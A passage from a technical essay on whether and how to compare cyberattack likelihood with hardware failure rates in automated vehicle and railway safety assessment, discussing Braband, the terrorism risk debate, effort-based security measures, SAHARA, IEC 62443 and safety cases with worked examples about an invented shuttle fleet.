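In a later paper, *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) argues against using probabilities for security at all. Past experience can lose its value overnight when somebody discovers a new vulnerability. Targeted attacks don't happen at random, and the weaknesses they exploit are design flaws that are there from the start. A safety authority also has to accept the result, and it is hard to get a system approved based on a personal estimate when lives are at stake.

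The point about design flaws is weaker than the others because it applies equally to ordinary programming errors, which have no failure rate either. In that respect, an attack is no harder to compare with a hardware failure rate than a software bug is. The other points are stronger because attackers, unlike bugs, can choose when to act and get better at finding a way in.

Redundancy that protects against random failure may not protect against attack. If the hospital shuttle has two steering computers that fail independently, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given month, both will fail in the same month about once in a million months. But an intruder who exploits a software flaw in one computer can do the same to the other if it runs the same software, so the second computer adds no protection against that attack. The second computer may even help the attacker. Rosenstatter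 and Olovsson, in *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements*, describe a case in which each of two redundant modules treats the other as the active one, while the attacker sends the messages.

Safety engineers deal with a milder version of this problem when they estimate what fraction of failures has a shared cause, such as a voltage surge. For attacks, the equivalent fraction could be close to zero if the two computers have different software and different keys, or one if they are identical. Engineers can judge this from the design but not from records of past breakdowns.

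Rosenstatter and Olovsson point out that an attacker who has found a way into one vehicle can use it on every vehicle of that model, and sometimes on everything the manufacturer or supplier makes. A programming error is also present in every vehicle, but it usually causes harm in one vehicle at a time, when the right conditions arise. An attacker with a remote connection could trigger the error in all of them at nearly the same time.

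Engineers also combine failure rates and attack ratings differently. They add the rates of separate failures, whereas the example rule in ISO/SAE 21434 gives a threat the rating of its easiest attack path. Both methods can be correct. One attacker who picks the best of ten paths succeeds as often as that path works, so the maximum is the right figure for that attacker. But different attackers act separately, so their successes over a year add up as failures do.

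The difference between attacks and failures matters more when engineers remove a cause. Suppose one attacker a year tries the best route, which works 50% of the time, while the next best works 40% of the time. If engineers block the best route, the attacker switches to the other, and expected successes fall only from 0.5 to 0.4 a year. If 0.5 and 0.4 were the failure rates of two components, fixing the first would reduce the total from 0.9 to 0.4. An engineer who treats attack paths like component failures will therefore overestimate the benefit of each defence.

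### The dispute over terrorism

American risk analysts have argued over the same question for terrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security produced a bioterrorism assessment based on probabilities. A committee of the National Research Council criticised it in 2008, arguing that terrorists watch the defences and adapt. The committee wanted analysts to work out attack probabilities from the terrorists' goals and choices instead of asking experts to estimate them.

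The disputed formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. This is *a* × *p* times the harm, except that *a* is now a probability instead of the number of attempts. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors and can't show how best to divide a budget.

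Suppose a shuttle depot has no guard on half of all nights. On those nights, thieves try to break in with a probability of 0.2 and succeed with a probability of 0.8. On guarded nights they don't try, but their probability of success would be 0.2 if they did. Multiplying the average probability of an attempt (0.1) by the average probability of success (0.5) gives 0.05 successful break-ins a night. This ignores the correlation between the two. Thieves try only when the depot is unguarded, so the true figure is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08.

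Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defend the use of probabilities in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argue that a probability is always a degree of belief, whether it concerns a machine failing or terrorists attacking. Analysts can state a baseline probability given the present defences and what they know of the attackers, and revise it when either changes. They concede that experts find absolute probabilities very hard to judge, but think that experts can more easily say which of two attacks is more likely.

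Ezell and colleagues also argue that words are worse than numbers for expressing likelihood. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". One of them meant a probability of 65 percent, but the State Department understood something considerably lower. When he asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The "medium" likelihood that the EU's experts gave to 14 attacks on vehicles could be misunderstood in the same way.

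Brown and Cox (2011) give a strong reply in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. They imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender is probably ready for, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work. The attacker chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Manufacturers keep their TARAs confidential, which stops attackers from simply reading the rankings, but an attacker can still learn a good deal from which parts of a vehicle the manufacturer has protected.

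Secrecy doesn't help in Brown and Cox's other example. An attacker can try plan A, which both sides think has a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, which they think has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. An analyst using conventional methods would predict that the attacker will choose plan B and recommend spending everything on defending against it.

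But suppose the attacker can research plan B and find out in advance whether it will work. There is a 40 percent chance that it won't, in which case the attacker turns to plan A. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The improvement is only about 7 percent, and if the research were less informative, the conventional recommendation would be right. The mistake comes from using what the defender's experts know now to predict an attacker who will know more by the time of the attack, so it can happen even when the experts' judgement is good. Attackers on vehicles are well placed to do such research, since they can buy a spare unit and practise on it for months.

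In a second paper, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) respond to Ezell's claim that intelligence analysts already take the terrorists' knowledge into account. They write that analysts can't take account of what they don't know. They also cite research in which experts' forecasts of political events and conflicts were slightly less useful than random guesses.

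### What a budget needs

Brown and Cox suggest that the defender should use a range of attack probabilities instead of a single value, and choose the option whose worst result over that range is the least bad. A range is also enough for the manufacturer with the two projects.

Halving the hardware failure rate would spare the invented fleet one dangerous failure a year. If attacks came every *T* years, separate keys would spare about 1,000 / *T* vehicles a year by limiting each attack to one vehicle. That is 100 vehicles a year if *T* is 10 years, 10 if it is 100 and 1 if it is 1,000. If the projects cost the same, the keys are the better purchase unless such attacks are rarer than once in 1,000 years. The managers therefore only need to decide whether they believe attacks are more or less frequent than that.

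The attackers' response can shift this threshold. If half of them responded to the new keys by attacking the update server, which still reaches 1,000 vehicles, the keys would spare only 500 / *T* vehicles a year, and the threshold would fall to 500 years. If the keys protected only ten vehicles per attack, the threshold would be ten years, and the calculation might not settle the matter because well-informed people could disagree about whether attacks are that frequent.

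This use of numbers avoids most of Braband's objections. Nobody has to defend a single probability before an approval authority, and the manufacturer can show how wrong its assumption could be before the decision would change. The approach works for choosing between defences, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Effort in place of time

A failure rate counts failures per hour, but hours are a poor measure of how hard attackers have tried. A vehicle that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, however weak its defences are. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) therefore proposed replacing time with the effort that attackers spend. This effort may include working hours, money, skill, practice on another system, or the size of a bribe. Engineers could then state the mean effort to the next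 breach, or the probability that a system withstands an attack of a given effort.

In the simplest version of this idea, each extra hour of effort has the same small chance of success. If the mean effort to a breach is *m* hours, an attack that uses *e* hours succeeds with probability

p = 1 − e^(−e/m)

where the *e* outside the bracket is the mathematical constant. Suppose the shuttle's mobile unit has a mean effort of 2,000 hours. An attack of 200 hours would succeed with a probability of 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. If a fleet attracted three such attacks a year, it would suffer about 0.29 breaches a year.

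The calculation combines how well the system resists a given effort with how much effort attackers put in each year. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately worked on only the first, which depends mainly on the system. The second depends on the world around the system and is much harder to find out. Separating the two is useful because a manufacturer can at least measure the resistance. Feasibility ratings are also meant to measure it, but a point of attack potential is not a unit, whereas an hour of skilled work is. Money is also a unit, and Oberti and colleagues calculated a target of €145,286 for an excavator's particulate filter.

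Littlewood and colleagues were cautious about the simple version. It implies that ten attackers who each spend 200 hours are as dangerous as one who spends 2,000, which seems doubtful. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so their chances may fall over time, but learning about the system raises them. Some systems might withstand any amount of effort. Once an attacker has found a weakness, further breaches may need hardly any effort and will come in clusters, so the formula fits only the first breach through each weakness.

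Littlewood and colleagues hoped that experiments would settle some of these questions, and advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those suffer enough breaches to study. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, carried out two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward. A key shared by a whole fleet needs very high security, so it would suffer too few breaches to study in this way.

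### What an empty record proves

People compare attacks with accidents when attackers have left a long record. Schneier's *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1* reports that Americans are nearly a thousand times as likely to die in an accident as to be killed by a terrorist. Terrorism deaths in the United States and Canada would have to rise 35-fold to reach a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, which established conventions treat as bordering on unacceptable. If the invented fleet-wide attack killed one person in each vehicle it endangered, somebody who always rode in the same vehicle would face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times that level.

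There are no published cases of a remote attack injuring people in a vehicle. This supports a far weaker claim about the likelihood of attack than a long test drive without a breakdown supports about the failure rate.

Suppose the invented fleet of 100,000 vehicles drives 2 billion vehicle-hours over ten years without a dangerous hardware failure or a fleet-wide attack. Using −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, as in the test-distance calculations, the manufacturer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of dangerous hardware failures is less than 3 / (2 × 10⁹) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per vehicle-hour. The hours of all the vehicles can be added together because their parts fail independently.

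For a fleet-wide attack, the vehicles don't count separately, so the record covers only ten years of one fleet. The 95 percent limit is therefore 3 / 10 = 0.3 attacks a year, or about one every three years. If each attack endangers 1,000 vehicles, this limit allows 300 endangered vehicles a year, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The same clean record gives a limit a thousand times higher for attacks than for hardware.

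To show that attacks happen less than once in 500 years, the manufacturer would need 1,500 years without one. Pooling the records of 30 similar fleets would cut that to 50 years, but only if attackers treated all 30 alike and didn't change their behaviour in that time. Attackers' behaviour rarely stays the same for 50 years, and vehicles rarely last that long.

Even these limits hold only if attacks arrive at a steady rate, which they wouldn't if a government were saving a hidden function for a crisis. Brown and Cox describe a related problem in an American project to forecast international crises. Its developers found that they could nearly reach their accuracy target with simple models that relied heavily on past events, but such models miss every new conflict. Similarly, a yearly prediction that nobody will attack a fleet would be right every year until the first attack.

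A record with no successful attacks is more informative if it counts the effort spent attacking. If a manufacturer hires testers who spend 6,000 hours trying to break into the mobile unit and fail, the simple formula supports a mean effort of more than 6,000 / 3 = 2,000 hours for a successful attack, with the same 95 percent confidence. This result holds only if the testers are as capable as the attackers, and only until somebody publishes a better technique. But a manufacturer can buy this kind of evidence before selling any vehicles, without waiting to see who attacks.

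### Joining the two analyses

Several methods bring the safety and security analyses together without a common rate. SAHARA, short for Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis, extends the HARA. Van Winsen (2017), in *Threat Modelling for Future Vehicles*, explains that engineers find threats with the STRIDE checklist and then grade the resources an attacker needs (R, from 0 to 3), the know-how (K, from 0 to 2) and the criticality of the threat (T, from 0 to 3). They look up the resulting security level, from 0 to 4, in a table. For any threat with a criticality of at least 1, a simple formula reproduces every entry but one:

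Security level = T + 2 − R − K

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 4 count as 4. The exception is the most critical threat combined with the hardest attack, which gets a 1 instead of the 0 the formula would give.

If engineers rated a takeover of the shuttle's mobile unit R = 1, K = 2 and T = 3, its security level would be 2. An attack through a device wired in at the depot, with the same R and T but K = 1, would have a security level of 3. As in HEAVENS, the rating ignores how long an attack takes, so half a year of work wouldn't change it.

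The shared procedure is useful because the hazard "the shuttle steers without a command" goes on one list whether a chip or an intruder causes it, and the two teams are less likely to disagree about how bad it would be. But a security level of 4 doesn't correspond to ASIL D, because the ASIL depends on how often the vehicle is in a dangerous situation, while the security level depends on what an attacker needs. ASIL D also comes with a hardware target and a list of recommended methods, but Rosenstatter and Olovsson note that SAHARA's developers don't describe how to derive requirements from its levels.

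THARA (threat/hazard analysis and risk assessment) also sets out a common framework for the two procedures. Any such framework can put attacks and malfunctions through the same steps, but the merged table still contains grades of effort for attacks and grades of exposure for malfunctions.

### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

Van Winsen proposes leaving out the likelihood of attack. Engineers would assume that an attacker has already got into the vehicle and rate only how severe the consequences would be and how well people could control them. He argues that manufacturers can't be sure a vehicle is secure to begin with, because it contains computers from many suppliers, somebody may have altered their software before assembly, and garages later connect equipment that the manufacturer doesn't control.

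An analysis that assumes a breach resembles a HARA, which assumes a malfunction. Assuming the breach puts attacks and malfunctions on the same basis, which no estimate of attack frequency has done.

Van Winsen tried the method on an emergency-brake warning that one vehicle sends to others by radio. If the vehicle's internal network has no protection, forging the message there gets a 4 for safety, the highest grade, because several vehicles could crash. If the vehicle signs its internal messages, as the EVITA project proposed, the rating for forgery drops to 0, but blocking the message still gets a 4. Engineers can thus see which danger remains after they add a defence, without having to imagine an attacker.

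His evidence that the method works in practice is thin. It consists of his own worked cases and an interview with a security architect at a European truck manufacturer, who found the method very complete but objected to rating controllability for privacy, since a driver can't control a data leak. Van Winsen then changed his formula so that controllability affects only safety:

Threat level = (S × C) + O + P + F

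*S*, *O*, *P* and *F* are the grades for safety, operation, privacy and money, and *C* is controllability. The company chooses the weight of each. The formula multiplies two grades, so Braband's objection applies to it too.

The method has a more serious problem for a driverless fleet. With nobody at the wheel, controllability will be at or near its worst grade for almost every attack on steering or braking, so the ranking depends on severity alone. The top safety grade covers fatal injuries in "multiple vehicles", whether two or 100,000, but the calculation for the invented fleet showed that the number of vehicles affected matters more than anything else. The method suits the design of defences inside the vehicle, but a manufacturer that used it to divide its budget would find a great many attacks tied at the top of the ranking.

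### Choosing an attacker

Railway engineers have another way to avoid estimating how often attacks happen. IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system must withstand. These levels measure something different from the four safety integrity levels (SIL) of the general safety standard IEC 61508, although the two scales look alike.

| Level | Safety integrity level: dangerous failures per hour | Security level: what the system must withstand |
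|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Simple means, few resources, general skills, low motivation |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, specific skills, moderate motivation |
| 4 | Up to 10⁻⁸ | Sophisticated means, extended resources, specific skills, high motivation |

Braband finds no simple match between the two scales except at the bottom. Careless operators and foreseeable misuse are safety hazards as well as security threats, so he proposes that every safety-related railway signalling system meet all 41 requirements of security level 1. Existing safety standards cover more than half of them.

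For the higher levels, engineers following a German guideline grade the resources and know-how of a realistic attacker from 2 to 4 and look up a provisional level. They may then lower it by one if the attacker has to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do only limited harm to safety. The shuttles would need level 4 against a criminal group with extended resources if it could cause a crash through a remote attack that is hard to trace. If the group had to enter the depot, level 3 would be enough.

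Attack potential measures the effort an attack needs, but not whether anybody has the means to carry it out. In the German scheme, the railway operator and the safety authority decide which attackers the system has to withstand, and this decision replaces a likelihood estimate. People can dispute the decision, but they can see who made it, whereas a feasibility rating can hide the same decision in its assumptions. Braband acknowledges that critics may find the scheme too focused on the attacker's capability, and suggests checking its result with an ordinary threat analysis.

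### Claims with conditions

A manufacturer can also keep the failure rate and state the condition it depends on. For example, it could claim that "As long as nobody outside the company can sign an update, the steering hardware fails dangerously less than once in 100 million hours." Safety engineers support the rate with their usual calculations. Security engineers support the condition with test results and evidence of how they protect the signing key, and they don't have to turn this evidence into a rate.

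Engineers present such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Adelard (2014), a London consultancy, listed supply chain integrity and malicious events after deployment among the topics that security adds to a safety case. Its staff have tried this kind of analysis on railways. *The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective*, by Bendele, Bishop and colleagues, describes work ranging from looking for weaknesses in the specifications of the European train control system to assessing a national installation.

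European railway law allows such arguments. According to Braband, a company can show that a system is safe enough by following accepted codes of practice, by comparing it with a similar system already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The first two methods do not require a risk estimate.

The drawback is that people remember the rate and forget the condition it depends on. A condition about attackers can also stop being true without any change to the vehicle. In *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite therefore want manufacturers to argue, before a vehicle goes on sale, that its present security risks are acceptable and that the company can find, assess and deal with new threats in time. The argument should include rebuttals, meaning reasons why the claim might be false. Cobos and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become box-ticking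 exercises and can lead their writers to look only for favourable evidence.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating driverless vehicles, is built around a safety case that should cover cybersecurity as well as malfunctions. ISO/TS 5083, which gives guidance on vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, deals with cybersecurity where it affects safety. Neither sets a permitted rate of attacks, so a manufacturer can follow both without comparing the likelihood of an attack with a failure rate.

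ISO/TS 5083 grew out of "Safety First for Automated Driving", a white paper by a dozen car manufacturers and suppliers. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Safety and Security in Automated Driving* describes the white paper as the security specialists' case for fitting their work into established safety practice. The blog expresses surprise that the white paper's list of manoeuvres for reaching a "minimal risk" condition includes an emergency stop. Stopping may be the best response when one vehicle's sensors fail, but an attacker who could trigger it in 1,000 vehicles at once would block a city's roads, even to ambulances, while every vehicle worked as its safety engineers intended.
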